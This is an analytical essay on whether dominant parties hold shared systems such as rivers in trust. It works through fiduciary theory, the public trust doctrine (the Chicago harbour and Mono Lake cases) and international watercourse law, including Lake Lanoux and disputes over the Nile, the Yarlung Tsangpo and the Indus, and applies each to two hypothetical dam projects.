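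A dominant party may not be the one maintaining the system. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) argues that the United States has repeatedly violated the role it claims for itself, at times undermining economic and political order, while Europe and China have performed important parts of that role. Many states contribute, and not necessarily in proportion to their power. If so, a dominant party's claim that only it can maintain the system needs evidence.

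The best reply to the objection separates duties from powers, as Hohfeld did. A duty to protect the farmers does not by itself give anyone legal power over them. The upstream party can perform much of its duty by leaving the water alone, which requires no extra control. Goodin went further and wanted to reduce the kinds of dependence that invite exploitation, where one side needs something that only the other can supply and can withhold at will. On that reading, the upstream party should help the farmers find a second source of water instead of offering to manage their supply more kindly.

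The duty that comes with power sometimes calls for restraint and sometimes for action, and someone has to decide which. Owen (2021), in *Solidarity and The Politics of Redress*, describes this difficulty as a paradox. A just remedy for structural injustice would give the people who suffer it a privileged place in the decision, yet they suffer it partly because they have no such place. A dominant party that acts for them without giving them a say leaves that part of the injustice in place.

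### What follows for Projects A and B

The view rules out Project B, whose gains would not cover the harm it does. Abandoning the project would leave the upstream party no poorer than it is today, so the cost of protecting the farmers seems reasonable.

Project A is permissible with compensation, as it was for Nozick, if money can protect the interests at stake. Compensation may not be enough if the farmers need the water to drink, or if the river is their only means of growing food. Because paying the farmers does not help the fish, it may also be inadequate for Jonas.

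Project A is harder to defend without compensation, because leaving the farmers with the whole loss would protect them poorly. The answer could change if the gain of 90 meant electricity for poor villages upstream. Those villagers would also be vulnerable to the upstream party's choice, so Goodin's principle would give that party duties to both groups. It would then have to compare the groups' needs as well as the money figures.

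A duty to protect people, like a steward's duty, may require an alteration, such as a dam against floods. Jonas's call for self-restriction suggests caution about such projects, while Young describes a responsibility to change things. In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin goes further than Young, arguing that people should use their positions in an unjust structure to disrupt it. Her example is the campaign for wages for housework.

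None of these theories gives a dominant party a general right to alter the system. Each could support a particular alteration, but would not settle whether it needs consent. The parent is a risky model here because the farmers can judge what is good for them. Parents may move a small child to another town without her agreement because she cannot yet make that judgment.

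## The case that the powerful hold a shared system in trust

If power creates a duty to protect the farmers, the upstream party can still run the river for its own purposes, as long as it does not harm them. On a more demanding view, the upstream party holds its control on behalf of others, like a trustee who has full legal power over a fund but may use that power only for the fund's beneficiaries.

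### What a fiduciary owes

Trustees are one kind of fiduciary, and lawyers, doctors and company directors are others. In *A Fiduciary Theory of Property*, the philosopher Rutger Claassen (2025) identifies three features of a fiduciary relationship: the fiduciary has discretionary power over another person's interests, that person is vulnerable to the fiduciary or dependent on it, and that person has to trust the fiduciary to act in his or her best interests. A patient under anaesthetic is in this position with a surgeon. The farmers are equally exposed to the upstream party's discretion, though they may rely on it only because they have no alternative.

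Fiduciaries owe duties of loyalty and care. The English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows how strict the duty of loyalty can be. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hand over both the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the renewal. The judge reasoned that trustees would otherwise have little incentive to try hard for the children they served. The duty of care is separate, so a loyal trustee who never looks at the accounts may still be negligent.

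On Claassen's account, loyalty depends on whose interests guide a decision. It rarely requires one particular choice. A surgeon may reasonably choose either of two operations, but she may not choose one because the maker of an implant pays her to. Courts can't read minds, so they forbid fiduciaries to put themselves in positions where their own interests conflict with those of their beneficiaries.

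The rule is less strict when the fiduciary is also one of the beneficiaries. If five business partners appoint one of themselves as manager, she decides for all five and may take her own share into account. An upstream party that counts as one of the river's beneficiaries could likewise give its own interests as much weight as the farmers', but no more, which brings its role close to that of an ordinary steward.

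### Owners as office-holders

Religious traditions have long taught that owners hold their goods partly for others. In Catholic teaching, as Claassen describes it, the goods of the earth are for everyone, so owners must use theirs in ways that also serve the common good. Thomas Aquinas concluded that people should share their surplus with people in need. In one Jewish view, owners are custodians of what God has entrusted to them, and Islamic thought starts from a similar position. Believers can therefore say who set up the trust and on what terms. Claassen wants a version of this idea that people can accept without the theology, and he builds it in three steps.

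Claassen starts from the legal theorist Larissa Katz's view that ownership is an office, a position that outlasts the person who holds it. When someone sells a house, everyone who needed the old owner's permission to enter now needs the new owner's, without having agreed to anything. According to Katz, the state gives owners the authority to set the agenda for a thing because people fight less when it is clear who decides. She still lets owners pursue their own interests. Arthur Ripstein, another legal theorist, objects that real officials have to serve the purpose of their institution: "'Do whatever you want' is not a mandate." Claassen accepts that Katz's office imposes only a general duty to uphold the property system, and no duties to particular people.

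The next step adds duties that an owner owes to particular non-owners. No contract can cover everything that might happen. A supplier may invest in serving one customer, who can then hurt it badly by not ordering again. Property law also has gaps, which leave people affected by an owner's choices even though they never agreed to deal with him. The farmers resemble both groups, because they dug their ditches relying on the river and no contract protects them. Claassen holds that where such a gap creates a serious risk that the owner will exploit others, meaning take unfair advantage of them, the owner has a fiduciary duty not to do so.

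Judgments of unfairness depend on a theory of justice, and Claassen assumes an egalitarian one in which everyone has a claim to meet their basic needs. He imagines competing owners of desert wells who all charge the market price of $20. In his view, they still exploit a thirsty traveller who cannot afford it. A critic could reply that the state should cap the price or help the traveller pay, and that owners need only obey the law. Claassen answers that such a law enforces a duty the owners already had, much as child labour was exploitative before any state banned it.

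The answer works well for child labour, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a well owner may charge what the market will bear. Claassen acknowledges that he presupposes the egalitarian theory. The duty he proposes is also much weaker than the one in *Keech*, because it lets owners keep their profits as long as they exploit nobody, while the trustee of the market lease could keep nothing.

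The last step is enforcement. A legal fiduciary duty leaves the decision with the owner and lets a court review it, whereas a law that caps water at ten dollars a bottle takes the decision away. The duty may work better where regulators know less than owners do. Claassen's example is a Dutch case from 2021, in which a court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions on the basis of a duty of care rather than a specific emissions law. The appeal court overturned the order in 2024, though it accepted that a company could in principle breach such a duty.

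The American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that courts can make large technology platforms loyal to their users, because the platforms' profits and duties to shareholders conflict with that loyalty. Claassen responds by proposing that the beneficiaries get votes. Workers could elect some of a company's directors, or the people who depend on a resource could own it as a cooperative. On a river, the farmers might sit on a commission and vote on when to release water.

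Ripstein and others object that treating ownership as an office brings back feudal property. A feudal lord held his land on condition that he served a superior, and it gave him authority over the people who worked it. Claassen concedes that feudalism treated property as a kind of trust, but denies that every trust has to be feudal. In his version, owners and non-owners are equals. That is a good reply as long as somebody can enforce the owner's duty, but an owner who decides alone what his dependants need, and whom nobody can sue or outvote, differs little from a kindly feudal lord.

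### States as trustees of humanity

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, applied the idea to states. He wrote that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but is now more like owning a small flat in a crowded tower with two hundred families, none of whom can move out. To extend his comparison, a family may paint its own walls, but the other families have a legitimate interest in whether it removes a wall that holds up the floor above.

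In *AJIL Symposium* (2013), his summary of the article, Benvenisti gives three reasons why a state owes something to foreigners. First, people cannot run their own lives if they have no voice in the decisions that determine what they can do. Second, governments must recognise that all individuals matter equally, and so must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, since the earth belongs to everyone, each state has to explain why it keeps part of the earth for itself.

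He draws modest duties from this, chosen so that states can still favour their own citizens. A state must take foreigners' interests into account and give those it affects a voice in its decisions. It must accommodate them when it can do so without loss to itself, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties hold whether or not other states do the same.

Criddle and Fox-Decent set a higher standard in *Fiduciaries of humanity* (2016). As they restate it in *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018), international law lets states hold public power only if they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. They also argue that no party may dictate terms to an equal, so states in a dispute should negotiate in good faith and, if that fails, go to an impartial third party. They describe states as joint stewards of the earth's surface and argue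 that each must therefore help to protect refugees, who would otherwise be trespassing wherever they went.

Their first principle applies less clearly to a river than to refugees. An upstream state that closes a gate controls the water but has no legal authority over the farmers across the border, and it is debatable whether they are subject to its power in the required sense. The ban on dictating terms applies more clearly. It would stop the upstream state from altering the river alone, even if its plan were good for everyone.

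Talk of trusteeship has a bad history. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) called the welfare of peoples in former German and Ottoman territories "a sacred trust of civilisation" and put them under the rule of Britain, France and other powers. Benvenisti replies that his theory gives foreigners a voice in the powerful state's decisions but gives that state no authority over theirs. This removes the licence to intervene, but the powerful state still usually judges for itself whether it has listened.

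In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti welcomed this as support for his theory in an essay whose abstract appears in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026). The support is limited because advisory opinions do not bind states and the court was discussing fairness between generations. A state could accept that it holds the climate in trust for future generations and still deny that it has a similar duty to a neighbour that shares its river.

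### Chicago's harbour

Within a country, courts have enforced the idea through the public trust doctrine, the rule that a government holds certain natural resources for the public and may not freely give them up. The leading American case arose from an 1869 grant by the Illinois legislature, which gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, reaching a mile out from the Chicago shore. The legislature repealed the grant four years later, but the railroad insisted that it still owned the land, and the state sued.

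The Supreme Court decided for the state by four votes to three in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). Justice Stephen Field wrote that Illinois held the lakebed in trust so that the public could sail, trade and fish on the water above, and did not own it as it might own farmland it meant to sell. The state could no more abandon this trust over a whole harbour than it could abandon its police powers. At most, it could make a grant that a later legislature could revoke. The dissenters thought the grant was valid and that the state should pay if it wanted the land back.

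Field allowed a state to grant parcels of lakebed for wharves and piers that helped shipping, or parcels whose loss would not substantially impair the public's interest in what remained. Illinois could change the harbour a good deal, but it could not hand over control. In Hohfeld's terms, the legislature had a disability, meaning that it lacked the power to make a permanent grant of control, and not merely a duty to refrain from making one.

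### Mono Lake

A trustee must also look after what it holds, and a dispute over Mono Lake, a salt lake near Yosemite, tested how far that duty goes. In 1940 California gave Los Angeles permits to take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed the lake. The officials regretted the likely damage but believed the law ranked household water first and left them no choice. According to *Mono Lake Basin*, a page by the State Water Board, which regulates California's water rights, the lake fell 45 feet (about 14 metres) between 1941 and 1982. It lost half its volume, and the remaining water grew saltier, which threatened the brine shrimp that feed huge numbers of migrating birds. A bridge of dry land also let coyotes reach an island where gulls nested.

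The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and others sued the city in 1979. The city relied on its permits, while the conservationists relied on the public trust. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court refused to let either body of law simply override the other. It held that the state keeps control over its navigable waters, so nobody can acquire a permanent right to take water in a way that harms those waters. This rule covered the city's diversions from non-navigable streams because they damaged a navigable lake.

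The court also accepted that California might have to allow some diversions that harm public waters, because its cities and farms depend on water from far away. Before allowing them, the state must consider the damage and, where feasible, protect the public's uses of the water. It may also reconsider old decisions. Nobody had properly weighed the harm to Mono Lake in 1940, so the court required that it be done now. The ruling did not itself reduce the diversions.

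The city did not have to change its practice until 1989, when a county court halted the diversions, according to a State Water Board timeline. In 1994, after a 43-day hearing, the Board issued Decision 1631, which set a target of 6,392 feet above sea level and expected the lake to reach it by 2014. Until the lake reaches 6,391 feet, the city may take no water when the lake is below 6,377 feet, 4,500 acre-feet a year when it is between 6,377 and 6,380 feet, and 16,000 when it is higher. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) In the 1970s the city had taken nearly 100,000 a year. The city must also leave enough water in the streams for fish and restore the stream channels. A 2021 order requires it to modify a dam to allow larger flood releases, so in this case caring for the public's waters requires an alteration.

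On 1 June 2026 the lake stood at 6,382.9 feet, according to the campaign group Mono Lake Committee (2026). It had regained about 11 of the 20 feet between its lowest level and the target. The group's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026) forecasts a slight fall by April 2027, with the city planning to take its full 16,000 acre-feet.

The two sides disagree about why Mono Lake is low. In Sierra Wave's *LADWP Announces Annual Mono Lake Level Reading*, the city's water department attributes the level mainly to rain, evaporation and runoff and points to a rising trend over three decades. Ring (2026), who opposes further limits on the city, cites the department's forecast that the lake will reach its target in 22 to 26 years. But climate scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, working for the State Water Board, found that the lake is unlikely to reach its target under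 the present limits on diversions. They also identified the diversions as the main cause of today's low level, as reported in Mono Lake Committee's *State Water Board's March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026). Their finding deserves more weight than either party's forecast. The Board has since told its staff to prepare a hearing on changing the diversions, according to a State Water Board (2026) notice.

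Los Angeles could complain that it had built aqueducts relying on permits the state itself had issued. Underkuffler, in *Property, Sovereignty, and the Public Trust* (2017), argues that reliance alone cannot settle such disputes. She discusses a South Carolina landowner whom a new law stopped from building on the shore. The law seemed to harm him, but his building might have harmed his neighbours by eroding their land. The US Supreme Court required compensation in his case unless the restriction had been part of his title from the start. California's public trust fits that exception because, on the state court's reasoning, the city never had a permanent right to harm the lake.

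### What courts will not enforce

In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government over climate change in *Juliana v. United States*. They argued that the government had violated their constitutional rights and its duty to hold the atmosphere and other resources in trust by promoting fossil fuels. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and reduce the carbon dioxide in the air.

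In 2020 a federal appeal court accepted that climate change was injuring some of the young people who had sued the government, and that government policy had contributed to it. It still ordered the case dismissed, by two votes to one. The majority held that designing and supervising the plan the plaintiffs wanted would require policy choices that belong to Congress and the president. The plaintiffs amended their claim, but the appeal court ended the case in 2024 and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

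The *Juliana* ruling concerned what a court could do, and it did not decide whether the federal government is a trustee. The judges in the Illinois case only had to uphold the repeal of a grant, and the California judges could send the Mono Lake dispute back to an agency with power over a few streams. In *Juliana*, a court would have had to oversee a whole country's energy policy for decades. A public trustee can therefore owe a duty that no court will enforce, and courts are least able to enforce that duty when the trustee has the most control.

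### What a trustee may alter

The trustee with the child's failing shares could sell them without asking, but he could not rewrite the terms of the trust to make himself a beneficiary. Likewise, an upstream party that held a river in trust could build a dam the farmers never voted for, provided the decision served the beneficiaries, but it could not decide that the farmers' interests no longer counted.

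The result for the two projects depends on how strict the trust is and who benefits from it.

| Version of the trust | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee for the farmers alone | Only if the farmers receive the whole gain of 90 | Not allowed |
| Trustee for the farmers and itself | Allowed with a fair division of the joint gain | Not allowed |
| Claassen's owner | Allowed if it exploits nobody | Allowed if it exploits nobody |
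| Benvenisti's minimal duties | Allowed after hearing the farmers, short of a catastrophe | Allowed after hearing the farmers, short of a catastrophe |

If the upstream party were a trustee for the farmers alone, it could keep no profit, as in *Keech*. It would have to pay them the full 90 from Project A, which is 30 more than they would lose. Project B's gains would not cover their loss. If the upstream party is also a beneficiary, it could pay the farmers 75 for Project A, and each side would gain 15. Other splits could also be fair, since poor farmers might deserve more, but it would be hard to call the upstream party loyal if it left them with the whole loss.

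The bottom half of the table is surprisingly permissive. If the farmers are prosperous enough to lose 120 to Project B and still meet their basic needs, Claassen's theory gives them no grounds for complaint, although other parts of the law might. Benvenisti's minimum requires the upstream state to accommodate the farmers only when doing so is costless, so the state need not give up Project B, which would cost it 90. Both theories protect people against the worst uses of power, but neither comes close to requiring the upstream party to manage the river for the farmers' benefit.

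### A trustee whom nobody appointed

The upstream party can object that it never agreed to be anyone's trustee. Many lawyers think that a person owes fiduciary duties only if they have undertaken the role, expressly or by implication. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this position in *Galambos v. Perez* (2009). A bookkeeper had lent her employer's failing law firm about $200,000 without asking for security. The court held that her vulnerability did not make her employer her fiduciary, because he had never undertaken to put her interests first.

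Claassen points out that the law recognises fiduciaries for children and comatose patients, who cannot consent. This answers only half the objection, because the guardian has normally agreed to the relation even though the patient hasn't. A better reply is that a party can undertake a role by seeking the power that comes with it. Los Angeles applied for its permits, and a state that builds a dam chooses to control a river it could have left alone. The reply is weaker for a state that merely contains the river's source. The farmers' vulnerability is a better basis than trusteeship for imposing duties on that state before it builds anything.

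The trust also has no document setting out its terms. The person who creates a private trust states its purpose, but judges had to work out the purposes of the public trust from custom. At first these were navigation, trade and fishing. By the time of the Mono Lake ruling, California's courts had added the protection of wildlife and scenery. This allowed the courts to address a kind of damage that few people had worried about in 1940, but Los Angeles could not have known when it built its aqueduct that it would one day have to give up water to protect gulls. Open terms are most dangerous when the trustee decides what they mean, as the colonial powers did.

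Conflicts between beneficiaries are a familiar problem in private trusts. If a widow receives the income from a fund for life and her children then inherit the rest, she gains from risky, high-return investments and they gain from safe ones. The trustee must be impartial, which means giving proper weight to both interests but not necessarily treating them alike. This is manageable with one family and one fund, but harder when the beneficiary is the public. California holds its waters in trust both for the people in Los Angeles who drink Mono Lake's water and for those who want to keep it in the lake.

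The Canadian court saw the same difficulty in *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), where residents of care homes claimed that the province owed them a fiduciary duty over the fees they paid. It rejected the claim, reasoning that a government that has to serve everyone can rarely owe such loyalty to one group. The more people a trustee must serve, the harder it is to show that a decision was disloyal, because almost any decision helps some of them. Judges therefore tend to require less in such cases, as the California court did when it required the state to consider the damage to the lake and avoid it where feasible. Under a duty of that kind, the farmers get a hearing and a reason for the decision, but the upstream party may still decide against them.

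## The case for equal rights of use: rivers and other systems that cross borders

A trustee must put the farmers' interests first, but most states have never agreed to do that for their neighbours. International law treats an upstream state as one of several users with equal rights. That state may use the river for its own purposes as long as it does so reasonably and takes care not to cause the others significant harm.

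The argument for equal rights of use starts from the weak point in Attorney General Harmon's opinion. The downstream state is sovereign too, so sovereignty alone can't settle the dispute.

The opposite extreme to Harmon's view, which lawyers call absolute territorial integrity, would give the downstream state a right to the river as it flowed before anyone built anything upstream. In Hohfeld's terms, the farmers would have a claim against every alteration, even one that did them no harm.

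A right to an unchanged river is hard to defend between equals. An upstream state would need permission even to store floodwater that would otherwise run to the sea. The right would also permanently favour whichever state developed first. Flat land near a river's mouth is often the easiest to irrigate, so a downstream state may have farmed it for centuries before a poor neighbour in the hills can afford a dam.

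Equal use gives each state a privilege to use the river and a claim to a fair share of it, but the shares may differ greatly in size. A desert country of forty million people may have a right to much more of the river than a rainy country of four million.

### Fair shares and significant harm

Article 5 of the 1997 United Nations convention requires states to use a shared river in an "equitable and reasonable manner". Article 6 lists what they must consider: natural conditions such as climate, each state's social and economic needs, how many people depend on the river, the effects on other states, existing and potential uses, how economically each state uses the water, and whether alternatives exist. No factor automatically outweighs the rest, and no kind of use has inherent priority, although Article 10 gives special regard to "vital human needs" when uses conflict.

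Suppose an upstream town with no other supply wants drinking water, while the farmers downstream grow cotton and lose half their water through leaky ditches. Human need, the lack of alternatives and the farmers' waste all favour the town. If the upstream state instead wants the water for ornamental lakes, and the farmers feed a poor region, the same factors favour the farmers.

Most disputes are less lopsided, and because the listed factors have no weights, each side can stress the ones that suit it. This is the main weakness of equitable use. A fixed formula, such as dividing the water by population, would be easier to apply but would ignore rainfall, poverty and everything else that makes a division fair. This vagueness does the most damage where no court has jurisdiction, because each state then judges its own share.

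The no-harm rule requires a state to take care that activities under its control do not significantly damage other states. It applies to more than rivers. Less than fifty years after Harmon had dismissed Mexico's complaint, the United States brought one against Canada over air pollution. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941), a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland in Washington State.

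A state that causes harm despite taking proper care has not broken the no-harm rule, but unless the neighbour agreed to the use, Article 7 still requires the state to take all appropriate measures to remove or reduce the harm and, where appropriate, to discuss compensation. It must do this with due regard for Articles 5 and 6, which implies that a fair use may leave a neighbour with some significant harm. Upstream states therefore tend to stress equitable use, which allows for new projects, while downstream states tend to stress the no-harm rule, which protects their existing uses.

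The convention binds only states that have joined it. The General Assembly adopted it by 103 votes to 3. China voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia, India and Pakistan were among the 27 states that abstained. None of these five has joined. They must still follow customary international law, which includes equitable use and the no-harm rule but not the convention's exact deadlines.

### Notice without a veto

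Before a state starts works that may seriously affect its neighbours, Article 12 requires it to notify them and send the technical data, including the results of any environmental impact assessment. The downstream state then has six months to study the plans, and can extend this by another six if they are especially difficult to evaluate. The upstream state may not start during this time without the downstream state's consent. If the downstream state objects and gives documented reasons, the two must negotiate in good faith, and the downstream state can ask for a further pause of six months. It can therefore delay the works by about 18 months at most, but cannot forbid them. After that, the upstream state may build, subject to the rules on fair use and harm. It may start at once if public health or safety urgently requires the works.

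An earlier dispute over a lake in the Pyrenees shows why the downstream state has no veto. France wanted to divert the lake's water to a power station on its own side of the mountains, but the water naturally flowed into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France first planned to return only as much as the Spanish users needed, then offered during the talks to return an equal volume through a tunnel upstream of those users. Spain still objected, arguing before the Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) that an 1866 treaty required its prior agreement.

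The arbitrators decided for France. They reasoned that a duty to obtain prior agreement would let one state paralyse another's authority over its own territory, and they found no such duty in customary law. France still had to consult in good faith and take reasonable account of Spain's interests in its plans. It would have breached this duty by breaking off the talks without justification or by systematically ignoring Spain's proposals. The two countries later settled the details in the *Agreement between the government of the French Republic and the Spanish government* (1958).

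The Lake Lanoux decision gives less support to projects that keep the water. Spain was due to receive as much as before, and it had not claimed that the returned water would be polluted or otherwise harmful. But the farmers below Project A would lose part of their supply.

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended work on its part in 1989 over environmental worries and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute on its own territory, and from October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90% of the river's water through a canal before returning it downstream. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had no right to abandon the project. It also ruled that Czechoslovakia was entitled to build the substitute but not to put it into operation, because doing so took control of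 a shared river unilaterally and deprived Hungary of its equitable share. The court reasoned that Hungary had consented only to a diversion that both countries would run.

Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor, argued that even if the diversion was unlawful, it was justified as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take in response to another state's wrong. The Court rejected this argument because the diversion was out of proportion to Hungary's breach, and a state does not lose its share of a river by breaking a treaty about it.

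*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay authorised on a river it shares with Argentina, without first informing the joint commission as a 1975 treaty required. The Court found that Uruguay breached its duties to inform and negotiate, but that the evidence did not show unlawful pollution from the one mill in operation. It also held that international law requires an environmental impact assessment whenever a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The assessment must be done before the project starts, but each state may decide its contents in its own law.

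The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running. A state that skips consultation may therefore keep what it has built even if it loses in court.

Customary law has another gap. In 2015 the Court held, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, that a state planning a project must notify and consult its neighbours if its assessment confirms a risk of significant harm. But that state carries out the assessment itself, and if it finds no such risk, it can deny that it owes anyone notice. Article 18 of the convention partly closes this gap by letting a worried neighbour demand an explanation and then talks.

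### More care from those who can do more

Due diligence is the level of care a party must take, judged by its conduct and not only by the result. In its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice explained how a state's capability affects that level. The General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate. The Court answered unanimously that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system, and that the seriousness of the threat makes the standard of care stringent.

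How much care a state must take depends on the science, the risk, international standards and the state's own means. A rich state with satellites and climate scientists must foresee and prevent more than a poor one, but a poor state still has to do what it can. Likewise, an upstream state that has accurate flood forecasts and opens its gates at night without warning may breach a duty that a state without river gauges would not.

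For Goodin and Miller, the ability to help could itself create a duty. Under the no-harm rule, every state already has the duty, and its capability determines how much care it must take. A dominant party therefore owes more care than a weak one, but this does not make it a trustee for the others.

The opinion is not binding, because the Court was advising the General Assembly, not deciding a dispute. But the duties it describes do bind states, through customary international law, which applies to all of them, and through treaties, which apply to their members. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in January 2026, but on the Court's reasoning it still has the customary duty. The Court also warned that a state may be acting unlawfully if it fails to protect the climate from emissions, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, and that it may then have to stop and pay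 for the damage.

The judges did not hold any particular state responsible, limit emissions or award compensation. A state seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the unlawful conduct and its own loss. That link is much harder to show when the harm comes from emissions, which mix in the atmosphere with those from every other country, than when it comes from a closed gate on a river.

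### Ethiopia's dam on the Nile

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. In 2015 Ethiopia, Egypt and Sudan signed a declaration of principles in which they accepted both equitable use and the duty not to cause significant harm. They also promised to agree on rules for filling the reservoir. Ethiopia began filling it in July 2020 without an agreement, as Africanews' *New Nile dam talks end without agreement* (2020) reported. It inaugurated the dam in September 2025.

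Egypt and Ethiopia each have a strong point under Article 6. Egypt's president said in October 2026 that the Nile supplies more than 98% of his country's renewable water, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers*. Ethiopia needs electricity, and its turbines return the water to the river.

Egypt and Sudan also rely on a 1959 agreement that, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026), gives Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year and Sudan 18.5 billion. Ethiopia had no part in that agreement, so it does not have to respect those allocations, although the farms and cities that grew up under them still count as existing uses. Ethiopia's reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, according to allAfrica, which is about the same as the two countries' combined annual allocation.

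That matters most in a drought. According to Africanews' *Egypt and Sudan welcome US offer to resume mediation* (2026), the parties disagree about how Ethiopia refills the reservoir, how much it must release in dry years and how to settle future disputes. Egypt and Sudan want a binding agreement, but Ethiopia will accept only guidelines. In a joint statement of 2 November 2026, the downstream governments called for prior notice, consultation and consensus. The law supports them on notice and consultation, but a general requirement of consensus would give them the veto that the Lake Lanoux arbitrators refused to Spain.

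The law seems to have had little effect on what Ethiopia did. Talks stopped for three years, resumed in 2023 and stalled again in 2024, according to TRT World's *Egypt, Sudan say Ethiopia's Nile dam represents a 'threat'*. Meanwhile, Ethiopia finished the dam. It filled the reservoir over several rainy seasons, which eased the effect downstream, but the unfinished dam could not have held all the water at once. Ethiopia's prime minister says that the dam has caused no harm. A long drought would test that claim better than the years since 2020 have. On 24 November 2026 Egypt and Sudan described the dam as a continuing threat, according to Mereja Media's *Red Sea access*.

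### China's dam on the Yarlung Tsangpo

In July 2025 China started work on a 60,000-megawatt hydropower project on the Yarlung Tsangpo, a Tibetan river that flows into India and Bangladesh. Bangladesh relies on the river for 55% of its irrigation, according to Global Voices' *Water wars and hydro-hegemony in South Asia* (2025). A report by Bangladesh's environment ministry found that a 5% fall in flow could reduce farm output in some regions by 15%. Bangladeshi officials asked China for its feasibility study and assessments of the dam's environmental, climate and disaster risks.

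Thakuria's *Chinese Dam in Tibet* quotes China's answer that the project is "fully within China's sovereignty", which resembles Harmon's position. But China also says that rigorous evaluations found no harm to its downstream neighbours' water resources, a defence Harmon would have thought unnecessary. The no-harm rule has apparently affected how China justifies the dam, but has had no visible effect on its construction.

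China's second argument also uses the gap in customary law, since a state that finds no risk of significant harm can deny that it has to consult its neighbours. They cannot test that finding without the studies behind it.

Satellite images analysed by an Indian start-up show new roads and cleared villages at the main dam site. The Asian Age's *China's Mega Dam Near Arunachal Enters Advanced Construction Stage* treats the images as evidence that China is already diverting the river. NDTV's *Fresh Construction At China's 'Mother Of All Dams', Geospatial Survey Shows* says more cautiously that the work may be preparation for a diversion but that the images cannot establish this.

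India has no comprehensive water-sharing treaty with China and is planning its own dam downstream, partly as a buffer against sudden releases from Tibet. The dam would store about 9.2 billion cubic metres of water. Many people living near the site oppose it because they expect to lose their homes. When neighbours don't trust an upstream state's assurances, they may protect themselves by altering the river further, which harms other people.

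### India and the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 set a fixed division instead of weighing factors. India received three eastern rivers and Pakistan three western ones, which cross Indian-controlled territory first. India may build hydropower plants on the western rivers, with strict limits on how much water they store. Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) notes that both countries honoured the treaty through three wars. In April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India declared the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denies any role in the attack.

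On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration set up under the Indus Waters Treaty held unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the court reasoned that neither side may suspend the treaty alone and that sovereignty does not give a state the right to do so. It held that India's allegations about terrorism, even if true, would not amount to a material breach of a treaty about water. It also found that the suspension failed the conditions for a lawful countermeasure, as Czechoslovakia's diversion had. The court ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at its Ratle hydropower plant until 90 days after a technical expert rules on the design, probably in July 2027.

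India replied that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects, according to *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026). It has never accepted this court, and argues that the treaty does not allow a court and a technical expert to consider the same dispute at the same time. The World Bank, which appointed the expert and the court's chairman in 2022, acknowledged "practical and legal challenges" in running both, according to *The river in between* (Khan, 2026). But India's objection is about who may judge it, and gives no reason to think that one side can suspend a treaty by itself.

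The Indus is the best evidence among these disputes that law can restrain an upstream state. For 65 years, India designed its plants on the western rivers under a treaty that restricted storage. Those restrictions still limit India, which remains years away from large-scale storage or diversion, according to Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026). Steep valleys and high costs are also part of the reason.

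The protection is weakening as India builds infrastructure to divert water. Zee News' *As Indus Waters Treaty remains in abeyance, India's water war on Pakistan* reports that work has begun on an 8.7-kilometre tunnel to carry water from the Chenab basin, which the treaty assigns mainly to Pakistan, to a river system that India may use freely.

Disputes that reach the news are a poor sample, because reporters seldom cover a river that two states share without trouble. Those unreported cases may look more like Lake Lanoux, where France changed its plan during the talks and lost little by doing so, because it could still generate electricity while returning the water. Ethiopia, China and India all regarded their projects as vital, and none of them has stopped building because a neighbour appealed to the law.

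### Projects A and B as uses of an international river

If the farmers live in another country, their losses of 60 and 120 would almost certainly count as significant harm. The upstream state would then have to assess either project, notify the farmers' government and negotiate in good faith.

| View | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sovereignty | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| Right to an unchanged river | Needs consent | Needs consent |
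| Equal rights of use | May go ahead after notice and talks, if the state limits the harm | May not go ahead unless urgent needs justify it |

Project A could be a reasonable use because it leaves the two sides better off in total. The farmers could press for compensation, but the convention requires states only to discuss it "where appropriate", so the farmers cannot count on receiving 60. Nozick protects them better on this point because he would insist on full payment.

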